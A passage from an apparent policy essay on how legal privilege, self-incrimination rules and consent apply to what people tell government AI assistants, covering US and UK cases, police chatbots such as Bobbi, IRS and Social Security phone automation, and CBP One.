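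The injunction remains in force while the case continues. A federal judge in Massachusetts issued another injunction in February, and the appeals court for that region held a hearing on the data sharing on 7 October. Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, reported that the appeals judges worried the government's reading of the law would let it target almost anyone's tax records. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Under these injunctions, ICE can still obtain an address through a proper request.

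ICE already had the records when the courts stopped the procedure. In the September ruling, the judges described unlawful disclosures as difficult or impossible to remedy. The taxpayers also depend on ICE's data security. A Treasury inspector general questioned that security in June, according to ABC News' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026).

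Section 6103 of the US tax code generally requires investigators of non-tax crimes to get a judge's order before they can see information a taxpayer supplied herself, other than details such as her name and address. This protection probably extends to what she writes in an IRS chat. No comparable statute specifically covers GOV.UK Chat.

### Privilege for conversations with AI

Investigators already use chats with commercial assistants. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes how the US Justice Department cited the ChatGPT history of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom it accused of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles. He had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. Malkin notes that the traditional privileges for conversations with lawyers and therapists do not cover such chats.

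Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Heppner* in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence, and later sent the results to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents on his devices. Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney–client privilege did not protect them:

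- Claude is not a lawyer.
- Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose chats to others, including the government, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality.
- Heppner was not using Claude to obtain legal advice from his lawyers, who had not asked him to use it.

Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because the documents were not the work of Heppner's lawyers and did not reflect their strategy. He suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude.

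In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. She was suing her former employer without a lawyer, so her own preparation counted as work product. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and found that using it did not disclose her work to her opponent. Neither ruling binds other courts, but the two can be reconciled, since Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner was not.

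In both cases the user had typed into a private company's product, and the dispute was over whether an opponent could obtain the material. A claimant who confides in a state chatbot has already told the state, which can use her admission without a subpoena and perhaps without going to court. The benefits department could suspend her payments or start checking her bank records because of a chat it never offers as evidence, and privilege would do little to prevent this.

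Rakoff's point about privacy policies would count against her if the agency's notice allowed sharing to prevent fraud. But a judge would also have to consider questions that did not come up in *Heppner*, such as whether the agency had promised to keep her words confidential, whether a statute limited their use, and whether she had a right to stay silent.

British courts are unlikely to create a new privilege for what people tell a government assistant. In the *Prudential* case in 2013, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants who advise on tax, and left any extension to Parliament. The case for extending it to a chatbot that tells users it doesn't give advice is even weaker than the case for accountants.

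### Where a limit could lie

Complete secrecy would be hard to defend. If a man tells a benefits assistant that he is going to kill himself tonight because his payments have stopped, an agency that ignores him may let him die. Serious fraud also harms people. A gang that claims benefits with stolen identities takes public money and can leave the people it impersonated with debts in their names.

A state-run service can promise confidentiality and still make exceptions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line, whose *Terms of Service* allow it to share what people tell it only if they agree, if they want further care, in an emergency, or where federal law requires it. This is a good model, although Congress can widen the last exception by passing new laws.

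The case for disclosure is strongest when someone's life is in immediate danger. Even then, software shouldn't call the police by itself. If 100 in a million conversations involve a real emergency, a program that detects 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. A trained person should read the alert first, and whoever receives the information should be barred from using it to review that person's benefits. GOV.UK Chat is also poorly equipped for a rescue, because its filter would reject a message containing the phone number of the person in danger.

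Serious fraud is harder to define. An agency could set a financial threshold, such as £5,000, and call anything above it serious. But if the boyfriend in Leeds earns enough to cancel out the claimant's £425 a month, she would be overpaid £5,100 after a year without reporting him. The threshold would then cover her as well as the gang, even though she was frightened and had just asked how to put things right.

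A better limit would require a court order that names a person and rests on evidence from outside the chats. Investigators could then obtain the gang's conversations once they suspected it, but could not search everyone's messages for confessions. Some fraud that people mention only to the assistant would go undetected, but the department would not have heard about most of it otherwise.

GDS could also store less, since a court can't order it to produce a conversation it has already deleted. When a user clears her history, GDS could delete the server copy too. She could save her own copy in case an answer turned out to be wrong. GDS could check the quality of its answers on samples without login codes.

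## Self-incrimination and police assistants

Some police forces now run their own AI assistants. Deleting chats early would prevent investigators from getting them, but police forces have reasons to keep them. Someone who admits an offence to a police chatbot may still be protected by the *privilege against self-incrimination*, which stops the state from forcing people to give evidence that could help convict them.

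The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In England the privilege comes from the common law and covers suspects before trial as well as witnesses and defendants, according to Tunkel, in *Self-incrimination and the European Convention*. In American law it depends on three conditions:

- **Compulsion.** The state has to force the person to speak, for example by punishing silence.
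- **A testimonial statement.** The evidence has to convey what is in the person's mind. A blood sample doesn't, and neither does a recording that police use only to compare voices.
- **Criminal jeopardy.** The answer has to carry a real risk of helping to convict or punish the person for a crime.

A typed confession to an assault is testimonial and carries an obvious risk of prosecution. Compulsion is much harder to show, because most people open a chatbot by choice. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* describes a Missouri teenager whom police accused of vandalising 17 cars. Police say that about ten minutes after the damage ended, he began telling ChatGPT about it and asked whether he could go to jail. They found the conversation on his phone. He would have little basis for claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, because nobody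 made him type it.

### When officials have to give a warning

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects before questioning them in custody. Officers have to tell a suspect that he can stay silent, that prosecutors can use what he says against him, and that he can have a lawyer, whom the state will provide if he can't afford one. *Custody* means an arrest or a similar restraint on his freedom. *Interrogation* means questions, or conduct that officers should expect to draw an incriminating reply. Police have to give the warning only when both conditions are met, even if they already suspect the person.

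England and Wales have a different test. Under Code C, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer who has grounds to suspect someone of an offence must caution him before asking about it if a court might hear the answers. This applies even if the suspect is on his own doorstep. The caution tells him that he need not say anything, that leaving out something he later relies on in court may harm his defence, and that his words may become evidence. Other officials who investigate crimes, such as benefit fraud investigators, must follow the same rule. If an officer or official fails to give the caution, the judge can exclude the answers as unfair but does not have to.

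A person chatting at home is therefore much more likely to be entitled to a caution in England than to a *Miranda* warning in the United States.

### Psychiatrists, probation officers and tax agents

No court appears to have ruled on an admission to a police AI assistant. The closest precedents involve state employees whom people did not see as interrogators, or saw as having other roles too.

In 1973 Texas charged Ernest Smith with murder after an armed robbery in which his accomplice shot a shop clerk. The trial judge asked a psychiatrist, James Grigson, to find out whether Smith was fit to stand trial. Grigson spoke to Smith in jail for about 90 minutes and reported that he was fit. After the jury convicted Smith, Grigson was the state's only witness at the sentencing hearing. He testified that Smith felt no remorse and would commit similar crimes again, and Smith received the death penalty.

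In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the Supreme Court overturned Smith's death sentence because nobody had warned him that he could stay silent or that the state might use his answers to seek his execution. The state argued that a psychiatric diagnosis was not testimonial, but the Court disagreed because Grigson had based his diagnosis on Smith's account of the robbery and on what Smith left out. Grigson had examined Smith as a neutral doctor, but once he testified for the prosecution, his role became much like that of a state agent repeating what a prisoner had told him. The Court added that the privilege against self-incrimination would not have been an issue if the state had used the results only to decide whether Smith was fit for trial.

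An agency therefore can't rely on calling its chatbot neutral. If a jail's health assistant asks a prisoner about violent thoughts and a prosecutor later quotes the answers at his sentencing, his lawyers have a good argument under *Estelle* for excluding them. The case helps someone using an assistant at home much less, because the Court relied on the fact that Smith was in custody and a court had ordered his examination.

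In *Mathis v. United States* (1968), a revenue agent visited a man serving a sentence for an unrelated offense in a Florida prison and asked whether he had prepared certain tax returns. The agent called it a routine civil inquiry and gave no warning. A criminal investigation began eight days after the agent's last visit. The Supreme Court held that Mathis should have received a *Miranda* warning because tax inquiries often lead to prosecutions. The Court narrowed this ruling in *Howes v. Fields* (2012), holding that being in prison does not automatically count as custody for *Miranda*.

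In *Beckwith v. United States* (1976), two tax crime investigators questioned a man for almost three hours in a private house. They told him that he need not incriminate himself and could consult a lawyer, but they left out parts of the *Miranda* warning. The Supreme Court admitted his statements because he was not in custody. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that taxpayers can misunderstand what an inquiry is for, whether they have to answer and what may happen if they do, and that these mistakes can pressure them as effectively as confinement.

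Chatbot users can easily make the same mistakes. But under *Beckwith*, an American who confesses to a tax or police chatbot at home has no right to a *Miranda* warning, because he can end the chat at any time.

Marshall Murphy, who was on probation in Minnesota, was less free to walk away. He had to meet his probation officer and be truthful with her "in all matters". She learned from his treatment counsellor that he had admitted to a rape and murder in 1974, and she decided to report anything incriminating he told her. She then asked him to come in and discuss treatment. Murphy was angry that the counsellor had betrayed his confidence, and said he felt like calling a lawyer, but he confessed.

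The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984) that prosecutors could use the confession. People outside custody ordinarily have to claim the privilege by refusing to answer, and Murphy had answered. The Court would have excused his failure to claim it if Minnesota had threatened to revoke his probation for staying silent, but it found that the state had only forbidden him to lie.

A probation chatbot could cross that line through an ordinary design choice. If a weekly form asks about drug use and won't accept a blank answer, the user can't claim the privilege. If not submitting the form can also send him back to prison, his lawyer could argue that the state has punished silence. A "prefer not to answer" button would avoid this, as long as pressing it did not count as a breach.

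In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an undercover agent did not have to give a *Miranda* warning to a prisoner who did not know he was speaking to the state. Police had placed the agent in Lloyd Perkins's cellblock, dressed as a fellow prisoner. During talk of an escape, the agent asked Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone, and Perkins described a murder. The Court distinguished trickery by someone Perkins took for an equal from pressure by officials who appeared to control his fate.

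This reasoning could hurt a prisoner who confides in a wellbeing chatbot without knowing that prison staff read his messages, because a prosecutor can argue that he felt no official pressure. Justice Brennan agreed that Perkins was not entitled to a *Miranda* warning, but thought the trick might still violate his right to due process. A prisoner could try the same argument, though American courts tolerate a lot of deception. Brickey (2026), in *Police and AI*, notes that police are even allowed to show suspects fake evidence, and urges state legislatures to ban the use of AI to make it.

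### Answers that the law compels

Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had to answer government inspectors' questions about an illegal scheme to support the company's share price during a takeover. If he refused, a court could fine him or imprison him for up to two years, according to the Estonian human rights guide inimoigustegiid.ee's *Saunders vs. Ühendkuningriik*. Prosecutors later put his answers before a jury. He received a five-year prison sentence, which an appeal court halved, The Independent reported.

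In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that using the answers this way made Saunders's criminal trial unfair. The court did not stop governments from demanding answers for regulatory purposes, because the right to a fair trial did not apply to the inspectors' own inquiry. According to Lexploria's summary of a related case, prosecutors heard early on that the inspectors had found evidence of crimes, and chose to let the inspectors continue and pass on the transcripts. In 1999 Parliament restricted prosecutors' use of answers compelled under many laws of this kind.

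If a government made people answer an assistant under threat of a fine, *Saunders* would give them a strong argument for keeping those answers out of a criminal trial. The judgment is little help to people who use an assistant voluntarily.

### What police assistants ask, store and pass on

Thames Valley Police and Hampshire & Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi, which they call the first AI assistant in British policing, in November 2025. It answers non-emergency questions using the same information as the forces' call handlers. If it can't answer, or the user asks for a person, it transfers the conversation to police staff (BBC's *Police trial AI chatbot for non-emergency calls*). Bobbi draws on 91 approved articles, limits each reply to 350 words and connects to existing police systems, according to Salesforce, the software company behind it (*“Bobbi” Six Months On*).

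People cannot use Bobbi to report a crime, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025), but they describe crimes to it anyway. Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026) gives the forces' figures for the first six months. Bobbi handled about 200 conversations a day, and about 45% of them needed no police staff. Each day, it flagged at least one high-risk incident and an average of two cases of violence against women and girls.

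Essex Police also uses an assistant called Agent Bobbi. Its privacy notice, Essex Police (2026), is unusually clear that users may mention criminal offences and that the force may process their data to investigate or prosecute crime. The force tells users before the chat starts that they are talking to an AI. It keeps advice-only chats for 12 months and chats passed to a human operator for seven years.

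Essex Police limits access to authorised staff and approved suppliers, but this does not stop its own investigators from seeing an admission. The privacy notice explains how the police handle data, but it cannot replace a caution, which tells suspects that they can stay silent.

In the United States, some emergency call centres use AI voice agents for non-emergency calls, such as those about noise or stolen property. The software takes down the details, then files a report or passes them to the police. American courts also have chatbots, including SANDI, which guides people through the Miami-Dade courts, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025).

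Tools for people already under state control seem to be rarer, at least in public documents. In July 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice announced a pilot in which people on probation film themselves on their phones and answer questions about their recent behaviour. Software checks their identity and alerts probation staff to worrying answers. This is closer to Murphy's meetings than to Bobbi, because the user can't simply opt out.

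### The man who threw the first punch

Suppose a man in Oxford whose lip is bleeding tells a police assistant like Bobbi that he wants to report a fight outside a pub. A human officer would treat him as a victim or a witness at this point and would not caution him.

The assistant asks whether anyone needs an ambulance. The man using it replies that the other man has gone home with a bloody nose. An officer might now wonder who hit whom, but two injuries don't show who was at fault. She could reasonably ask him what happened, although a careful officer might caution him first.

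In his third message, he explains that he threw the first punch because the other man insulted his girlfriend. The officer now has grounds to suspect him of assault, so she has to caution him before asking anything else about the fight. A court would probably still admit the third message, because he sent it before there were clear grounds to suspect him. Code C requires officers to write down relevant comments that a suspect makes outside an interview and, where practicable, to let him check the record.

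English law allows someone to strike first, with reasonable force, if he honestly believes the other person is about to attack him. An officer would naturally ask the man next, "Did you think he was going to hit you?" If he says yes, he may have a defence, but if he says no, he was just angry, he loses most of it. He should know that he can talk to a solicitor before he answers.

In the United States, a human officer chatting with him online would not have to give a *Miranda* warning after any of the three messages, because he is at home and free to leave the chat.

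Whether Code C covers software is less certain. The code applies to police officers and to other people whose job is to investigate offences, and a force could argue that its chatbot only gives information. That argument would be convincing if the chatbot had only explained how to report a fight, but much less so if the force had programmed it to ask who started the fight and then given the transcript to a detective. Even if the code did not apply, a judge could exclude the later answers as unfair.

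The assistant should stop asking about the fight after the third message but keep the chat open to find out whether anyone is badly hurt, since a man who went home after a blow to the head may need an ambulance. It should then tell the user that the police may use what he has written, that he doesn't have to say more about the fight, and that he can get legal advice.

The assistant should also ask him before transferring him to police staff, except in an emergency. Under the Essex rules, a transfer can mean that his admission is stored for seven years instead of one. Any officer who reads the transcript will have grounds to suspect him from the start, so she should caution him before asking him about the fight.

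### Gaps in benefit and immigration cases

Most users of government assistants are worried about losing money or the right to stay in the country, and the privilege against self-incrimination gives them little protection against either. A person in the United States can refuse to answer an official's question in a civil case if the answer might help convict them of a crime, but not just because it might make them lose a benefit or lead to their deportation.

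Because the privilege against self-incrimination covers only answers that could expose someone to criminal prosecution, it protects some immigrants and not others. Someone who entered the United States secretly has usually committed a federal crime, so she can refuse to say how she crossed the border. But overstaying a tourist visa is usually not a crime. If an immigration chatbot asks a person who overstayed when her visa ran out, the privilege gives her no right to refuse, although her answer may be all the government needs to deport her. The government can often use even illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that the rule excluding such evidence from criminal trials generally does not apply there.

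The claimant in Leeds has a similar problem, since the benefits department can act on an admission about her boyfriend without prosecuting her. An official who is only checking whether her payments are right doesn't have to caution her, but an official with grounds to suspect her of fraud must do so before asking more about it. A single message can move the conversation from checking to suspicion, as happened with the Oxford man.

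Justice White argued in his *Mathis* dissent that requiring a full warning in every civil inquiry would be expensive and alarming, since officials ask huge numbers of routine questions simply to settle what people owe, and only some of the answers reveal a crime. That is a reasonable objection to reading every taxpayer her rights. But adding a sentence to a chat window costs almost nothing, so the argument now rests mainly on how people would react to the warning.

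### Warnings, fewer questions or use immunity

An **automatic warning** could appear before the first message or when the software detects an admission. Everyone would see the early warning, including victims. Waiting for an admission disturbs fewer people, but by then the user has already written something incriminating, and the software may misinterpret a message. A woman who writes that she pushed her husband away while he was choking her needs help, and a legal warning may make her think the police blame her.

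A formal caution might well have led some people who needed help from Bobbi to close the chat. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old boy who could not safely make a phone call while his father was making threats at home. He typed to Bobbi, which alerted staff, and officers came to the house. A mother who didn't want to bother anyone on the phone asked Bobbi whether her son's problems at school were a police matter. Both examples are success stories chosen by Salesforce, the supplier.

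Some evidence suggests that warnings deter fewer people from talking than one might expect. Beckwith kept talking for hours after he was warned. The criminologist Richard Leo observed 182 American police interrogations in the 1990s, and about 78% of the suspects gave up their *Miranda* rights, which suggests that warnings protect fewer people than lawyers hope. But people may find it harder to stop talking in a police station than at home, so Leo's figure may be a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot's warning.

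Careful wording and ordering of the warnings would help. An assistant could open by saying that it belongs to the police, that staff may read the chat and use it in an investigation, and that anyone in danger should ask for help now. If someone then admits to something, the assistant could check that everyone is safe before giving a fuller warning. A force could test several versions and measure how many people leave the chat, particularly those reporting violence at home.

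**Refusing to ask incriminating questions** is less likely to scare anyone away. The assistant could ask the Oxford man where he is, whether he is hurt and what help he wants, and leave the rest to a person who can caution him. It would have to avoid vague prompts such as "Tell me more", which invite the same answers as a direct question. But victims may have to tell their story twice, and some will give up before the second telling. People will also volunteer admissions, as the Oxford man may have done, so this remedy works best with a short notice at the start.

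**Use immunity** would let people speak freely by guaranteeing that prosecutors could not use their words against them. Its strength depends on whether it also covers evidence the police find because of those words. Suppose the Oxford man mentions that a doorbell camera faced the pub. A narrow guarantee would keep his chat out of court but let prosecutors show the footage. A broader one would exclude the footage too, unless the police could prove they had found it independently. In American law, the state can compel someone to answer incriminating questions over a valid claim of privilege only if it grants the broader version, which under *Murphy* must cover both the answer and its "fruits".

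For a voluntary police assistant, even the narrow version is hard to justify. If the man had phoned the police and volunteered the same admission, a court could probably hear it, and the person he punched has an interest in a fair prosecution. The broad version would be worse, since a guilty person could mention every piece of evidence in the chat and force the police to prove they would have found each one anyway. A police force also can't bind prosecutors by putting a promise in a privacy notice, so a reliable guarantee would need legislation.

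The case for immunity is much stronger when people have to answer. Someone on probation who risks prison by missing a check-in can't protect himself by closing the app, and a probation service may need honest answers about drug use to arrange treatment. The state could require those answers but bar prosecutors from using them or any evidence the police find through them. Staff could still act on an immediate threat to someone's life. Prosecutors would lose some confessions, but without immunity many people would probably lie about their drug use, and the probation service would learn nothing useful.

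## Mandatory digital channels and people who cannot opt out

People on probation who are assigned an app have to answer its questions because a court has ordered their supervision. Most people who use government assistants are under no such order, and agencies usually describe the tools they use as voluntary, but whether they are depends on what happens to people who refuse.

### When consent means little

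Under EU and British data protection law, a person's consent is valid only if she gives it freely, and it isn't freely given if refusing would harm her. The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds that people are unlikely to consent freely to a public authority, because it has much more power than they do.

Suppose an American delivery driver files his tax return and a fraud filter freezes his refund. (The average refund in 2026 was $3,275.) The IRS writes to ask him to prove his identity. To do this on its website, he has to upload a photo of his driving licence and a selfie, which he would rather not hand over. But his rent is due in ten days, no other agency can release the money, and the refund stays frozen if he doesn't respond. He uploads the selfie and ticks the consent box. The IRS now has a record of his consent, although he would have agreed to almost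 any terms to get the refund.

He can't go to another provider, and he can't wait for someone to offer him a better way because he faces a deadline and a penalty for not responding.

Consent to using GOV.UK Chat is more meaningful than consent to a mandatory channel, because people who decline can read the same guidance on the website or phone the department. It would be much less meaningful if departments relied on the chatbot to cut back their phone services.

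### Compulsory in law and compulsory in practice

A digital channel is mandatory in law when a rule requires people to use it to claim a right or meet a duty, and mandatory in practice when another route exists but mostly doesn't work. The delivery driver may be able to prove his identity by calling a phone line, but only 19% of calls to it reached a member of staff in the 2026 filing season.

A judge can strike down a rule that forces everyone online, but an agency's failure to answer its phone is much harder to challenge in court because the agency can point to the number on its website and blame its budget.

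### The Social Security phone agent

The US Social Security Administration pays about 74 million people, many of them old or disabled. In 2025 it put an AI agent on its national phone line while it was losing staff. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that about 6,200 employees had left by June and that the agent was handling nearly 41% of calls by July. Former officials said that the previous administration had tested a similar tool but held it back to clean up the policy data first.

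John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid an overpayment that it might later recover. The AI agent kept giving him stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the software seemed to break down. His question was the kind that most needs a person to answer it, because a wrong answer could leave his son in debt.

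The Social Security Administration says it cut the average wait to 5.6 minutes in the year to September 2026, from 28 minutes two years earlier, and that automation handled 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). Callers whose calls were handled this way didn't necessarily get what they needed. The average wait excludes people who hang up and counts those who accept a callback as not having waited on hold, according to the inspector general's explanation, which Foster relays in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*. If one caller holds for ten minutes and another gets a callback after 90, the reported average is five minutes, although the two waited 50 minutes on average.

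The New Republic, citing the Washington Post, reports in *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* that a draft of an earlier audit put the total wait in 2025 at between 46 minutes and more than two hours. The article says the published version left this out.

About 25 million calls to the Social Security Administration in the year to September 2025 ended without service, because the caller gave up or got a busy message. The agency served 68 million callers that year, according to Washington Examiner's *Social Security report confirms drastic improvements despite Warren’s disbelief* (2025). If the two counts don't overlap, about 27% of calls failed. The share of people who never got help must be lower, since many will have tried again. Moore, writing for a pensioners' group, notes that abandoned calls fell from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

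Some of that improvement came from staffing rather than software. The agency moved nearly 2,600 employees to support the phone line in the following year, and about 1,000 field office staff have been available to take calls every day since July 2025. The auditors did not check whether this slowed service at the counters, where people go when they can't get help by phone or online.

Disabled people may find both the Social Security Administration's automated phone system and its online identity checks hard to use. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund interviewed 52 lawyers and disability specialists, according to Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled*. They described callers whom the voice system could not understand and clients who could not pass the identity checks. The agency called the research biased. Interviews with advocates can't show how common these problems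 are, but a voice system is plainly a poor fit for someone with a speech impairment.

### The IRS after the staff cuts

The IRS workforce shrank by 27%, from about 102,000 employees in early 2025 to about 74,000 by the start of the 2026 filing season. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) nevertheless describes the season as going well for most people. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns, about 98% of them filed electronically, but people who needed help from an employee often struggled to reach one.

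Staff answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, against 12.4 million of 50.2 million the year before. The worst service was on lines that people call when the IRS is holding their refund or they can't pay what they owe:

| Phone line | Calls | Reached staff | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plans and balances due | 3.4 million | 31% | 45 minutes |
| Identity checks on frozen refunds | 2.4 million | 19% | 20 minutes |
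| Automated Collection System | 1.2 million | 55% | 19 minutes |
| Individual income tax | 2.7 million | 67% | 8 minutes |
| Tax law questions | 598,000 | 78% | 4 minutes |

These figures exclude calls that voicebots took. On the IRS's main group of 30 lines, staff answered 59% of calls if voicebot calls are excluded and 21% if they are included. The IRS's traditional measure for the same lines, which also excludes people who hang up before they join the queue, was 73%.

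IRS voicebots took 27.6 million calls across all lines, about a million more than the year before. The IRS counted only 17% of them as completed by the voicebot, while 46% went on to a person and 14% ended in a disconnection. At that completion rate, the extra million calls would have replaced about 170,000 conversations with staff, far fewer than the 2.5 million drop in calls that staff answered.

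The staff cuts don't explain all of this. The National Taxpayer Advocate had recommended that the IRS move some employees from phones to letters, because under the old targets employees spent over a million hours a season waiting for calls. That idle time fell to about 333,000 hours. But the change applied to the main group of lines, which doesn't include the two worst ones in the table.

An agency can make a website compulsory without meaning to. The US government was replacing paper cheques with electronic payments, with exceptions for people who couldn't receive them. By late April the IRS had sent about four million notices to people whose returns lacked valid bank details, telling them to log into an online account to correct the details or ask for a cheque. Most taxpayers have no such account, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report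 to Congress* (2026), and some could not set one up. The IRS didn't mention in the notice that they could also ask for a cheque by phone. Refunds were delayed by six weeks or more, and the median income of the people who got these notices was below $53,000.

### Britain's optional chatbot and its online benefit

At launch, GOV.UK Chat was available only to GOV.UK app users who signed in and opted in. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users. The app required an iPhone with iOS 16 or a phone with Android 10, and the chatbot worked only in English. Charity workers interviewed for Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* expected it to help many people but miss those in the most urgent need. This is a fair criticism of the chatbot's reach, but people without the app do not lose any rights.

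Universal Credit claimants in Britain normally have to apply online and then keep checking an online journal, where a missed message can lead to a missed appointment and a sanction. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, concluded in his 2019 report on Britain that making the benefit digital by default had put it out of reach for many people with poor digital skills. A 2018 survey by the Department for Work and Pensions had found that only 54% of claimants registered their claim online without help.

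More people are online now, and the government's 2025 digital inclusion plan put the number living largely offline at about 1.6 million. That figure is a poor measure of how many claimants are excluded, because it includes many pensioners, who claim other benefits, and omits people who have a phone but can't afford data, or who can send messages but get stuck on a long form. People who can't claim online can ask to claim by phone, and the government pays the charity Citizens Advice to help with new claims. Both are useful if claimants know about them and can reach someone.

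### CBP One

CBP One, used at the US–Mexico border, is a clear example of a government app that people could not refuse. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched it in 2020, at first mainly for freight companies. Axios' *Biden administration using surveillance app for asylum seekers* (2021) reported that officials were also using it to collect information about asylum seekers before they entered the country, with facial recognition and location data. The government called its use voluntary. In *The New CBP One App*, the American Immigration Council doubted that people who had waited in Mexico for a chance to seek asylum would feel able to refuse a photograph.

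In January 2023 the US government opened its CBP One app to asylum seekers who wanted an appointment at an official border crossing. A rule that took effect that May made using the app nearly compulsory, because people who had travelled through another country and arrived without an appointment were presumed ineligible for asylum, with limited exceptions. One exception covered people at a crossing who could prove that illiteracy, a language barrier or a serious technical failure had kept them from using the app. A judge found the rule unlawful in July 2023, but it stayed in force during the appeal.

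From mid-2023 the app offered 1,450 appointments a day, far fewer than people wanted, and many waited months. The app was available in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. Some Black applicants reported that it repeatedly failed to recognise their faces. Someone whose phone broke or who spoke only an indigenous language could argue for an exception, but first had to reach the crossing and persuade an officer to listen.

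The app also helped many people. More than 900,000 entered the country through it, according to CBS News' *Judge orders Trump administration to restore legal status of migrants*. Most received parole, a temporary permission to stay, and could wait for a decision without paying a smuggler or crossing a desert.

Donald Trump's administration ended CBP One appointments on 20 January 2025. Because the government had made the app almost the only way in, it could close that route within a day. People at the border learned within hours that their appointments were gone, according to ABC15's *Administration must restore legal status for thousands of immigrants, judge rules*. The American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025) puts the number of cancelled appointments at about 30,000.

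On 12 March the government moved CBP One's remaining functions to a new app, CBP Home, whose main purpose is to help people leave the country. In April the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) emailed people who had entered through CBP One. According to Mediaite's *Trump Admin Unlawfully Revoked Migrants' Status, Judge Finds*, the email began "It is time for you to leave the United States" and ended their parole immediately.

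In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Allison Burroughs, ruled that DHS had broken the law by ending parole without the required process. Her order covers people who entered between 16 May 2023 and 19 January 2025 (NPR, *Federal judge rules DHS illegally stripped immigration status from thousands*, 2026). DHS then began sending new notices, and in April a judge declined to stop them (Muyskens, *New Wave Of Migrant Parole Cancellations To Go On, For Now*, 2026). By July a judge had imposed limited sanctions on DHS after finding that it had essentially evaded the order (Muyskens, *DHS Sanctioned For Evading Migrant Parole Ruling*, 2026).

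There still appears to be no full public account of who can use the photographs and locations collected from users. The digital rights group Access Now sued for records in May 2024, and CBP released 11 sets of documents that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Border Agency Under Fire for App's Handling of Personal Data*. The government did reuse contact details that migrants had supplied to enter the country. CBP said it had sent the April emails telling migrants to leave to addresses it held for them, and that some had reached American contacts they had listed. The US Privacy Act would have given the migrants little help, since it covers only citizens and permanent residents.

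### Rights to an offline route

In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on a decree that required foreigners to apply online for certain residence permits. The court held that a government may require online applications only if people keep normal access to the service and can effectively exercise their rights. For residence permits, the government had to help people who struggle with the website and offer another way to apply to those who still can't apply online. The court annulled the decree to the extent that it provided no such alternative.

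This ruling is strong because it covers not only help with the website but also cases where that help fails. The government added a fallback in 2023, but applicants generally have to try the website and the official support first. If that takes weeks, the fallback does little for someone whose permit is about to expire. France's rights ombudsman reported in December 2024 that the online system was still causing massive violations of foreigners' rights. Some people had lost their jobs because their permits expired while the system failed to process their renewals.

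Belgium's Constitutional Court had faced a similar question in 2004, after the state stopped selling the printed edition of its official gazette and published new laws online. The court found this discriminatory because the state had done too little for people without internet access. The legislature responded with a telephone helpline and paper copies at cost price, and the court later accepted these measures. Campaigners have since challenged a 2024 Brussels ordinance that promises offline access to public services but lets public bodies limit it where the burden would be disproportionate. An agency that has already closed its counters could rely on this exception because reopening them would be expensive.

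British law has no general right to an offline service, but the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include a phone call or a paper form. This duty doesn't cover someone who is poor or bad with computers but not disabled.

### Why a right to review is not a right to talk

Data protection law gives people a limited right to human involvement in automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people usually have a right to have a human step in. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this rule by letting organisations make most of these decisions by computer if they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.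 Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

These rights apply only once there is a decision. A Universal Credit claimant who has broken her phone might miss a journal message about an appointment and spend two days trying to get through to explain. Neither an engaged tone nor a chatbot's reply telling her to check her journal is a decision about her, so she has nothing to contest. If an official sanctions her a week later, the rules on automated decisions don't apply because a person made the decision. She can use the ordinary right to ask for a reconsideration and then appeal, but the official who reconsiders the sanction can do so from the file, without speaking to her.

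People who can talk to a human early can often prevent a mistake in their case. A right to review comes only after payments have stopped, and it most helps those who can explain in writing what went wrong. Asylum seekers' words may already have been mistranslated, so a review on paper can repeat the error.

### People whom assistants help to reach the state

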